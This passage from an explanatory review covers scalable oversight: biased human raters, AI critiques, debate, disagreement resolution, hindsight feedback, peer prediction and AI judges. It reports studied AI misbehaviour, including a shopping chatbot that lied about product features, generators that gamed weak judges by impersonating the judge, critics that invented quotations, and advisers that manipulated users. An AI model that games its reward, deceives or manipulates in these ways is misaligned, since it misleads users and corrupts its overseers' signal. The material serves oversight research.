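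The main experiment gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received six AI-written suggestions of what to look up. The suggestions did not help. Those who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 74% of the time. A separate group of ten who never saw the AI's answers also scored 73%.

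Both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct.

People who research an answer and find no contradiction can be justified in trusting it a little more. Suppose a person starts at 75% confidence, and research exposes an error in a fifth of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. A person who finds no error should move to 79%. But confidence should drop to zero in the fifth of wrong answers that are exposed, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 63%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to whatever supported the AI. Some of the rise may also have come from people who had initially trusted the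 AI less than its track record justified.

A second wave of participants earned $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still grew. The quality of the suggestions probably contributed, since experts thought only 39% of them would lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. The suggestions also made people slower to accept the AI's correct answers without making them more sceptical of its wrong ones.

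Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the belief people were confirming was that the AI is usually right. Nobody had a reason to want a particular answer about surgery or Lojban to be correct. When an AI praises the café plan, the owner's trust in the AI and hopes for the plan both favour accepting the answer. If the AI instead reports the missing wages, that trust conflicts with the owner's hopes and might help the owner accept the bad news.

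### Showing evidence without a verdict

If people defer to an AI's verdict, showing them only the evidence may be better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 88% of the sentences correctly, compared with 81% for majority votes among people. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, judging 71% correctly compared with its 61%.

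The team compared ten ways of helping people with those sentences. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation or confidence made them rely on the AI too much. Showing only its search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people judged the uncertain sentences with this help and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy reached 91%.

As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the aids that steered them toward a verdict became harmful. A company that employs the same raters for months might therefore have to keep changing what it shows them.

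An aid of this kind for the café rater would show the list of monthly costs next to a café assistant's typical wage and leave the conclusion to the rater. An owner might find the two figures less insulting than a critique, but also easier to ignore, since nobody has said what they mean. Jain and colleagues used ordinary factual sentences, so their results do not support either guess.

### Critiques of welcome and unwelcome answers

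Developers use critiques because they don't know which café answer is right, so they will usually attach one to each answer. If they knew, they could attach a critique only to the wrong one.

In critiquing the pleasant answer, the AI critic points out the missing wages. This flaw is decisive, and an owner who had overlooked it may change their mind. In critiquing the correct answer, the critic objects that the chatbot only guessed the wage of $2,500 and that a part-time assistant would cost less. This is also true, but it does not save the plan, because even at half that wage the savings would run out in the twelfth month. An owner who wants the plan to be sound now has a respectable reason, supplied by an AI, to reject the answer they disliked.

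The simple model of an unwilling judge shows what can follow. Suppose an owner starts out undecided and finds each critique as convincing as 8-to-1 evidence. If the owner discounts unwelcome evidence by half (d = 0.5), only the critique of the pleasant answer loses force:

| Critiques the rater reads | Neutral rater's belief in the unwelcome answer | Belief at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
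| Of the pleasant answer | 89% | 74% |
| Of the unwelcome answer | 11% | 11% |
| Of both answers | 50% | 26% |

Two equally convincing critiques, one of each answer, cancel out for the neutral rater but make the correct answer less believable to the biased rater than if there were no critiques. Critiquing both answers therefore does not guarantee a fair result. A critic that objects only when it finds a serious flaw would help, because it would often leave the correct answer uncriticized.

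Another weakness of recursive critique is that raters who decide when to stop reading can stop at a level they welcome, because the levels alternate between good and bad news. For example, the first level might be that a plan is sound, the second that it leaves out the wages, the third that the wages are on another page, and the fourth that this page covers only the second year. Developers could require raters to read to the end, but could not make them give the last objection full weight.

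No study covered here has measured this asymmetry. Elasky et al. counted wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, but their judges had no stake in the answers. Jain et al. and Recchia et al. separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, but did not ask which answer people hoped for. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. measured how critiques changed ratings, but did not record whether the rater wanted the answer to be good.

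The closest evidence comes from *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), in which 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, after talking to an AI adviser. In half of the conversations, the adviser secretly tried to steer the person to a bad choice. Some participants also received private warnings from a second AI, the "warden", which checked the conversation for manipulation. The warnings cut manipulative advisers' success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, but they also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision when the adviser was honest.

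If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warnings do more good than harm only when more than about one adviser in five is manipulative. Most answers that RLHF raters see are probably not attempts at manipulation, though many may contain ordinary errors.

The investment task shows how a warning can reinforce what a person already wants. Participants were supposed to maximise their returns, and the honest adviser recommended the fund with the best expected result. Some participants were already inclined to avoid the worst possible outcome. The AI warden strengthened this inclination and gave them a reason to reject good advice by describing the adviser's focus on expected returns as possible manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues did not measure these preferences beforehand or compare cautious people with others, so the size of the effect is unknown.

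## Protocols that reward finding the truth instead of winning the rater's approval

A critique or a debate gives the rater more information, but the rater's verdict still determines the reward. Some protocols instead change what the rater evaluates, or base the reward on something other than the rater's verdict. Two models can settle their disagreement before a judge sees the result. A rater can wait to score advice until its consequences have appeared, or a formula can score an answer by comparing it with answers from other people or models.

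### Settling a disagreement before the verdict

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapt a technique from human mediation, in which a mediator helps two parties find out why they disagree instead of choosing between them. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Two models answer the same question separately and give their reasons.
2. If the answers differ, each model reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says whose argument is stronger on each.
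3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports its confidence.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, up to five times.
5. A judge reads their final positions and gives a verdict, which may overrule an agreed answer.

The models look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. One test question was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 answered (3 + 3/7) × 7. GPT-4o multiplied 3 by 7 and added 3, which also makes 24 but leaves a 7 unused. A judge who could not solve the puzzle could still check whether each answer uses all four numbers. In the café case, the crux would be whether the $8,000 includes the assistant's wages.

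Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were also AI models, but much weaker than the models they judged.

| Correct answers | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
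| Judge after two separate consultancies | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 points on average, but debate did badly in this test, where choosing between the two models' answers at random would have been right half the time. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judges did slightly better when each model made its case alone than when the models debated. A developer who knew which model was generally stronger could also have matched the accuracy of disagreement resolution, or nearly so, by always using that model's answers. But disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons after the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time, so its advantage does not come only from weaker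 models deferring to stronger ones.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the models' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether they had agreed on the right one. The results imply that about two in five discussions between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 ended in agreement on the wrong answer, even though one of the models had started with the right one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. The protocol helped only weak judges. For the two stronger judges in a further comparison, debate did better by about three points.

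### When both models make the same mistake

Disagreement resolution works only when the models disagree. If both have learned to please raters, both may call the café plan sound, and neither has an incentive to look for missing wages. The experiment could not show how often this happens, because the researchers kept only questions on which the models disagreed.

As a rough calculation, suppose each of two models misjudges 20% of plans like the café's, and the only possible answers are "sound" and "not sound". If their errors are independent, they disagree about 32% of plans and are both wrong about 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might after similar training, they disagree about 16% and are both wrong about 12%. If 62% of disagreements end in the correct answer, overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 84% with independent errors, but only to 82% with correlated errors.

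Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest, and they told the models to seek the truth but didn't train them to do so. When they also told one model to make the other party feel validated, or to resist doing so, accuracy on 126 questions stayed within about a percentage point of its usual 67%. This is mildly reassuring, but an instruction to be agreeable in one conversation is a much weaker influence than training on thousands of raters' choices. If developers rewarded both models whenever a human judge accepted their shared answer, the models would do best by agreeing on whatever the judge wanted to hear, while debate at least gives one side a reason to object.

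A human judge might also be less compliant than GPT-4o-mini. In the simple model of an unwilling judge, an owner who discounted unwelcome evidence rejected the critique about the wages even when nobody argued against it. That owner would also reject the models' shared answer, unless their agreement counted as further evidence.

### Rating advice after its consequences

When people rate advice on the spot, they have to guess how it will turn out, and their guess depends partly on what the AI has just told them. The pleasant café answer earns a good rating by promising a good year. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating later, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

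1. A user talks to the AI and makes a decision.
2. A second model, the simulator, works out what happens next. Developers keep the AI's claims out of its input, so the AI can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.
3. The rater reads the outcome and then scores the conversation.
4. Training uses these scores as it would in ordinary RLHF.

The main test used a shopping chatbot that knew the features of three products, which the customer could learn only by asking. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the feature the customer needed, to 1, for the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0. During training, another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the rater. When a small model, Llama-2-7B, was trained on immediate ratings, it learned to say that products had features they lacked. Its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale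 from −1 to 1, while the value of the purchases fell to −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, its rating was 0.41 and the purchase value was 0.18.

The researchers then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people, each of whom made one purchase decision. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

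| Human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought. A company that compared them by immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. OpenAI's trial of its GPT-4o update also relied on early reactions.

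However, people only tested the finished chatbots, and the ratings used in training came from an AI. To check that the AI's ratings resembled human ones, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios. The AI's preference matched the majority's every time, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 70%. The participants also had no stake in the answer, since the researchers had told them what to shop for, so they had little reason to mind hearing that a television had the wrong resolution.

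### What the simulation has to get right

Participants in the shopping study learned a fact from a product list, but the café owner would get a forecast, such as a simulated account that runs out of money in the tenth month. An owner who dismissed the chatbot's warning could dismiss the simulation for the same reasons. A real bank balance would be harder to dispute, but the owner would have to wait most of a year for it and would lose the savings in the meantime.

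Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by having Llama-2-7B predict the outcomes of its own advice. The value of purchases fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. They argue that a simulator's mistakes give the AI no reason to lie, because nothing the AI tells the user can change those mistakes. That is true, but the mistakes can still favour one answer. If the simulator assumes that the owner's $8,000 figure is complete, the café survives every simulated year, and training rewards the pleasant answer.

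The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that, if each period's outcomes count a fixed fraction as much as the previous period's, the error from stopping early shrinks geometrically as the simulation gets longer. But a short simulation can still miss a problem that takes time to appear. After six months, the café would still have $21,000 in the bank, so an owner who saw only that far might consider the warning alarmist.

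Raters also don't see the consequences of choices they didn't make. Liang and colleagues report that a chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The dishwasher the customer bought did have the racks, so using it would not have exposed the mistake. Similarly, an owner who heeds an unwelcome warning and doesn't open the café never sees the failure it prevented, so the warning gets little credit for being right. A simulator could address this by also showing what would have happened if the owner had opened the café.

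### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes an alternative to majority voting. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

In one example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict how others will answer. Most say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect others to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outvoted. Because both groups expect many yes votes, "no" gets more votes than predicted, so the method selects it.

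The same thing could happen with the café. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers, and 60 choose the pleasant one. Suppose they also know from experience that about 90% of people choose the pleasant answer when a plan is sound, and about 60% when it leaves something out. These are the percentages Prelec and colleagues use to explain the rule with a biased coin. If people start out thinking that both kinds of plan are equally likely, they can treat their own reaction as evidence:

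- Someone who preferred the pleasant answer gives the plan a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% chance of being sound, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% will choose the pleasant answer.
- Someone who preferred the unwelcome answer gives the plan a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% chance of being sound, and predicts 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%.

The average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66, or about 73%.

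| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, wrong | 73% | 60% | −13 |
| Unwelcome, correct | 27% | 40% | +13 |

The unwelcome answer wins with a minority of the votes. But if the plan had been sound, the pleasant answer would have won under the same rule, because 90% would have chosen it, more than anyone predicted.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. The art prices are the closest to a case of shared bias, because professionals know that expensive works are rare and so hesitate to call any particular work expensive. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the panel's majority was right only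 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

But participants in these studies had little reason to want Philadelphia to be the capital. With unwelcome answers, the rule works only if people understand how much others like good news. If the 100 raters overestimate how frank others are and predict that only half will choose the pleasant answer, its 60% counts as surprisingly popular and the wrong answer wins. If raters judging a sound plan expect 95% to choose praise and only 90% do, the rule rejects the deserved praise. The rule also needs an informed minority, so it can't reveal a missing wage that no rater noticed.

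A rater who wants the pleasant answer to win could also cheat by predicting that few others will choose it. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards people for accurate predictions and for giving answers that are more common than people predicted.

### Paying for honest answers without an answer key

The Bayesian truth serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction. The original peer prediction method, from 2005, pays people according to how well their report predicts that of a randomly chosen peer. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, but other strategies can pay at least as well when everyone adopts them. For example, café raters might all learn to choose the pleasant answer without reading the plan.

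Peer prediction could give human raters a bonus for honesty where no answer key exists, but like any bonus, it might not make them weigh unwelcome evidence more fairly. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that traditional schemes make honesty pay best on average, which is enough only if each extra dollar matters equally to the rater. They propose a scheme for two-way choices in which honesty remains the best strategy for a much wider range of people.

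### Scoring language models against one another

Developers can also apply these rules to models' answers, without human raters. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a model's answer by how much it helps a third model, the expert, predict what another model will say:

score = ln P(other model's answer, given this answer) − ln P(other model's answer)

If reading an answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the other model's answer from 20% to 50%, the score is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. Praise that would fit any business plan scores zero because it doesn't change that probability.

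The expert can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues used these scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness even when the expert was about a sixtieth of its size. AI judges that graded answers directly did worse than guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction worked well across large gaps in size. The theoretical guarantee for peer prediction holds only if the models share the same background beliefs or the pool of models is large and varied. An answer that mentions the missing wages also earns credit only if it helps predict what the other models write, so it may earn nothing if they all write about the owner's courage.

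Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, apply the Bayesian truth serum directly to sycophancy. They give a model a true-or-false question along with the user's opinion and sample a group of responses. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how the group will answer. Its reward is

ln(actual share of its answer / predicted share of its answer) + a score for its own prediction

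where the second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. With the votes and predictions from the café example, the first part would be about +0.42 for the unwelcome answer and −0.20 for the pleasant one.

After this training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4% of the time instead of 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method needed neither human ratings nor correct answers, though it used much more computing power than methods that train on correct answers. When the researchers dropped the score for predictions, the improvement disappeared.

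This is the most direct evidence that a reward without human approval can reduce sycophancy. But Mytsyk and colleagues stress that their reward draws out what the model believes, which may be wrong. The reward could stop a model from abandoning a correct warning because the owner objects, but a model that had missed the wages would still miss them. Mytsyk and colleagues also cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' warning that polling models can amplify misconceptions the models share.

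The surprisingly popular rule itself has done less well with models than with people. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) show that it has no advantage over a majority vote among language models under their assumptions. They estimated each model's predictions from how its answers correlated with the others', instead of asking the models for predictions. Their explanation is that the rule corrects biases shared by a crowd, and such biases are much weaker among models. An inverse version of the rule did beat majority voting. Sycophancy may be an exception because many models share it, but Ai and colleagues did not test questions on which a user wanted a particular answer.

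### Informing, delaying or removing the rater's reaction

Disagreement resolution gives the rater one agreed finding and a crux to check, but the rater still decides the verdict, so a wish for good news can influence the reward as much as before. The method is more useful for raters who can't check an answer than for those who don't want to.

With hindsight feedback, the owner rates the advice only after seeing an outcome, which makes it harder to reward a false promise. It also introduces a new kind of error, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. If a plan has an 80% chance of surviving the year, one simulation in five ends in failure, and the owner may then mark down an adviser who was right to call the plan promising. Showing raters the results of many simulated years would help, though raters can ignore a table of results more easily than a single vivid failure.

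The surprisingly popular rule still uses raters' reactions, but corrects them for how people expect others to respond. Only the methods that score models against one another remove human reactions from the reward entirely, and they lose useful information as a result. Raters may dislike an answer because it is confusing, needlessly harsh or useless to someone who has already signed a lease, and other models' answers may not reveal these real faults. A developer could score correctness by one of these formulas and ask people only about clarity and tone, but raters who dislike the news might then mark down the answer's tone.

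## AI judges, and training models on debated verdicts

Developers could also keep the debate but replace the human judge with an AI. An AI judge has no personal stake in the answer, and it can read far more debates than a human rater. But it has to be at least as accurate as the raters it replaces, and stay accurate when another model trains on its verdicts.

### AI judges that imitate people

Rahman and colleagues repeated their COVID-19 debates with AI judges. For some of the judges, they gave GPT-4o a persona that described one human judge's age, education, politics and beliefs about the virus. They also tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B without personas.

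| Judge | Right after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters know | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters don't know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, by 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The persona judges were significantly more accurate than the people they were meant to imitate.

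However, the personas did not make GPT-4o's verdicts after debates more like human ones. It agreed with the human judge on 66.1% of the claims with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims. The persona judges therefore shared few of the mistakes of the people they were modelled on. This is an advantage in a replacement for human raters, but it makes their results weak evidence of how debate affects a biased person.

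AI judges can also be too agreeable. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reports that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. Rahman and colleagues' breakdown of their consultancies implies that human judges were about as deferential, agreeing with the adviser in about 73% of sessions. It also shows that 60% of mainstream judges who began with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued for the wrong one, below the 72% estimated earlier from their overall reversal rate.

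Arnesen and colleagues made their judge less deferential by fine-tuning it on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies about short stories. That is reasonable when the people who gave the verdicts had no stake in the answer. But a judge fine-tuned on café owners' verdicts about their own plans would learn the owners' bias along with their good judgement.

### Giving an AI judge a false belief

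Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct AI judges with mistaken beliefs, using the same debates on unfamiliar science that they had shown to people. They wrote a true or false general belief into each judge's instructions, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and also ran the debates with no assigned belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for three of the judges. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a true belief are calculated from the paper's other percentages.

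| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 follow their assigned beliefs more closely, whether those beliefs were true or false. This barely shows in the averages. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy with assigned beliefs rose only from 51.5% to 52.5%, because its losses with false beliefs nearly cancelled its gains with true ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved toward the right answer whether its belief was true or false, but it was still wrong four times in five when the belief was false. The two other commercial judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, also became more accurate with false beliefs.

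With a single adviser instead of a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when its belief was false but fell from 92% to 75% when its belief was true. People had shown a similar pattern.

An assigned belief is an imperfect substitute for a human one. These models usually knew the answer when they had no assigned belief, so a model with a false belief is mostly setting aside what it knows because of an instruction. A person who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed doesn't have that knowledge. The assigned beliefs were also much stronger. Before debate, people with a mistaken general belief answered 28% of the specific questions correctly, compared with 4% to 17% for these three models.

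The instructions were also ambiguous, because they told the judge to answer authentically from the assigned perspective but to revise that perspective if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. A model could therefore look stubborn or open-minded depending on how much weight it gave to staying in character versus revising. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may reflect how models balanced these instructions rather than real changes of belief.

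An assigned belief also gives the judge no reason to want it to be true. Developers could tell a model that it owns the café and has resigned from a job to open it. The model might then write like a reluctant owner, but researchers would need to compare its verdicts with those of real owners before substituting it for them.

Weaker AI judges did worse. Carro and colleagues tested three small open models, and debate did not significantly improve any of them. Without an assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B's score fell from 72.3% to 47.5% with debate, so adding debate to a training system that used this judge would have made its verdicts useless. Human judges, who know less about these subjects than the commercial models do, benefited from debate, perhaps because it gave them facts the models already had.

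Discussion among AI judges often made their judgments worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these figures were 54% and 5%, and group accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In these panels, judges in the minority also gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion clearly helped only panels of seven that mixed several models, where accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. These panels also had varied personas, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or of personas made the difference.

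### Training debaters to win

None of the debaters in these experiments had been trained on the judge's verdicts. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training can change how both sides argue. Most experiments that train debaters use AI judges, because training takes far more verdicts than people could give. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that an AI judge supplies the reward.

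Arnesen and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024. They used the same kind of hidden-story questions as Michael and colleagues and assigned each debater an answer to defend. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers continued the debate from each one to estimate how confident the judge would finally be in the speaker's side. They then trained the model to prefer the more successful version. They did not train the judge on these debates or use the correct answers in training.

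The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before this training. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when judging debates between two copies of the trained model. Training a lone adviser the same way made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

Training led the debater to quote almost twice as many words from the story. The adviser seemed to quote less after training, though the trend was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quotations were repeated from its first. The adviser's gains also carried over less well to another AI judge than the debater's, which suggests it had learned to impress one particular judge.

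Rebuttals seem to have added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% when it read speeches for both answers by advisers who had not seen each other's arguments, and 68% with a single adviser. Debates with only one turn, which left no room for rebuttal, worked as well as debates with two.

The experiment shows that training can make debates more informative to a judge, but because these debaters had to defend whichever answer they were assigned, it does not show that a model trained this way gives more truthful answers when it can choose what to say.

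### Training a model to give better answers

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this second question at Google DeepMind. Their generator, called Alice, chooses its own answer:

1. Alice solves a mathematics problem and shows its working.
2. A critic, called Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker AI judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
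4. Alice's reward is the share of votes that accept the answer, r, and Bob's is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so the game is effectively zero-sum. A single model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both roles and learned from both. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique.

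The problems resembled those in a demanding American high-school competition, and each had a known answer. The researchers used these answers only to measure results, except in a third condition, where they rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. This condition shows roughly how much the model could learn from a perfect judge.

A judge can look accurate while catching few mistakes. Suppose that 73 of 100 solutions are correct, and that a judge accepts 70 of those but also 20 of the 27 wrong ones. It is right 77% of the time, although it misses most of the errors. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

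MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The judge in the example scores only 0.32.

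In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. Alice's rewards kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
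| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is only two points and comes from only three baseline training runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this overstates their confidence because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

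They think it matters more that accuracy lasted. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and the baseline's rising rewards would make it look as if training was going well.

The baseline model learned to exploit the judge by using authoritative language, declaring problems flawed and writing comments in its solutions as if the judge or Bob had made them. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The debate-trained model still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the impersonation habit.

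Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would make the errors in a wrong one easier to notice. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge chose partly for reasons other than correctness. This was a preliminary test with an AI judge, but it matters for RLHF, which usually relies on comparisons. Putting the two café answers side by side might make it easier for a rater to pick the pleasant one.

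### Why the critics needed a word limit

The critic, Bob, also exploited the judge's bias toward longer text. In preliminary runs without a length limit, his critiques grew long and won on almost every problem. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for exceeding the limit. Liu and colleagues had found signs of a similar bias in people, who seemed to favour the side with longer arguments in debates about detective cases.

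In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit. They see the 150-word limit as a compromise, since it may be too short to explain a subtle error. The limit also did not make Bob honest. In most runs, the instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But Bob earned nothing for confirming a solution that the judge then accepted, and by the end of training it rarely did so. It pointed out skipped steps, quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters.

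Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this, because the finished system keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the critique. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible, whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, it is acceptable for a critic to mislead the judge as long as its criticism leads Alice to give better answers.

Kenton and colleagues discuss an experiment by Wells and colleagues that came close to that outcome. It also involved training a generator and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn almost every solution in strong language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had the last word after a rebuttal, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it once the generator could no longer reply.

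Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results mainly to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of their easier problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions, so there was little left to learn about mathematics. To make room for improvement, Wells and colleagues restricted how much the model could reason before answering. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, which still had to learn to solve problems and to find errors.

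The word limits may explain at least as much. Without them, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic come to dominate in a similar way, and they now think debate training by default leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Nobody has yet varied problem difficulty and critique length separately, so their relative importance is unclear.

### When the judge is weaker still

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The baseline model learned to exploit this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it more. With the rebuttal, Alice became almost as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, a rebuttal had added nothing, and later rounds had likewise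 added little in the experiments without training. Extra rounds may therefore matter mainly for judges who can't work out the answer themselves.

However, the arguments became less honest. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice's rebuttals included accusations in capital letters. This reward produced these tactics, though a human judge might react differently to them.

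In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, and Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as without it, both with debate and in the baseline. The reward had also overridden Bob's instruction to be honest, so telling a model to be truthful would be weak protection if a judge consistently rewarded something else. Kenton and colleagues call the instruction to Alice a mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to correct.

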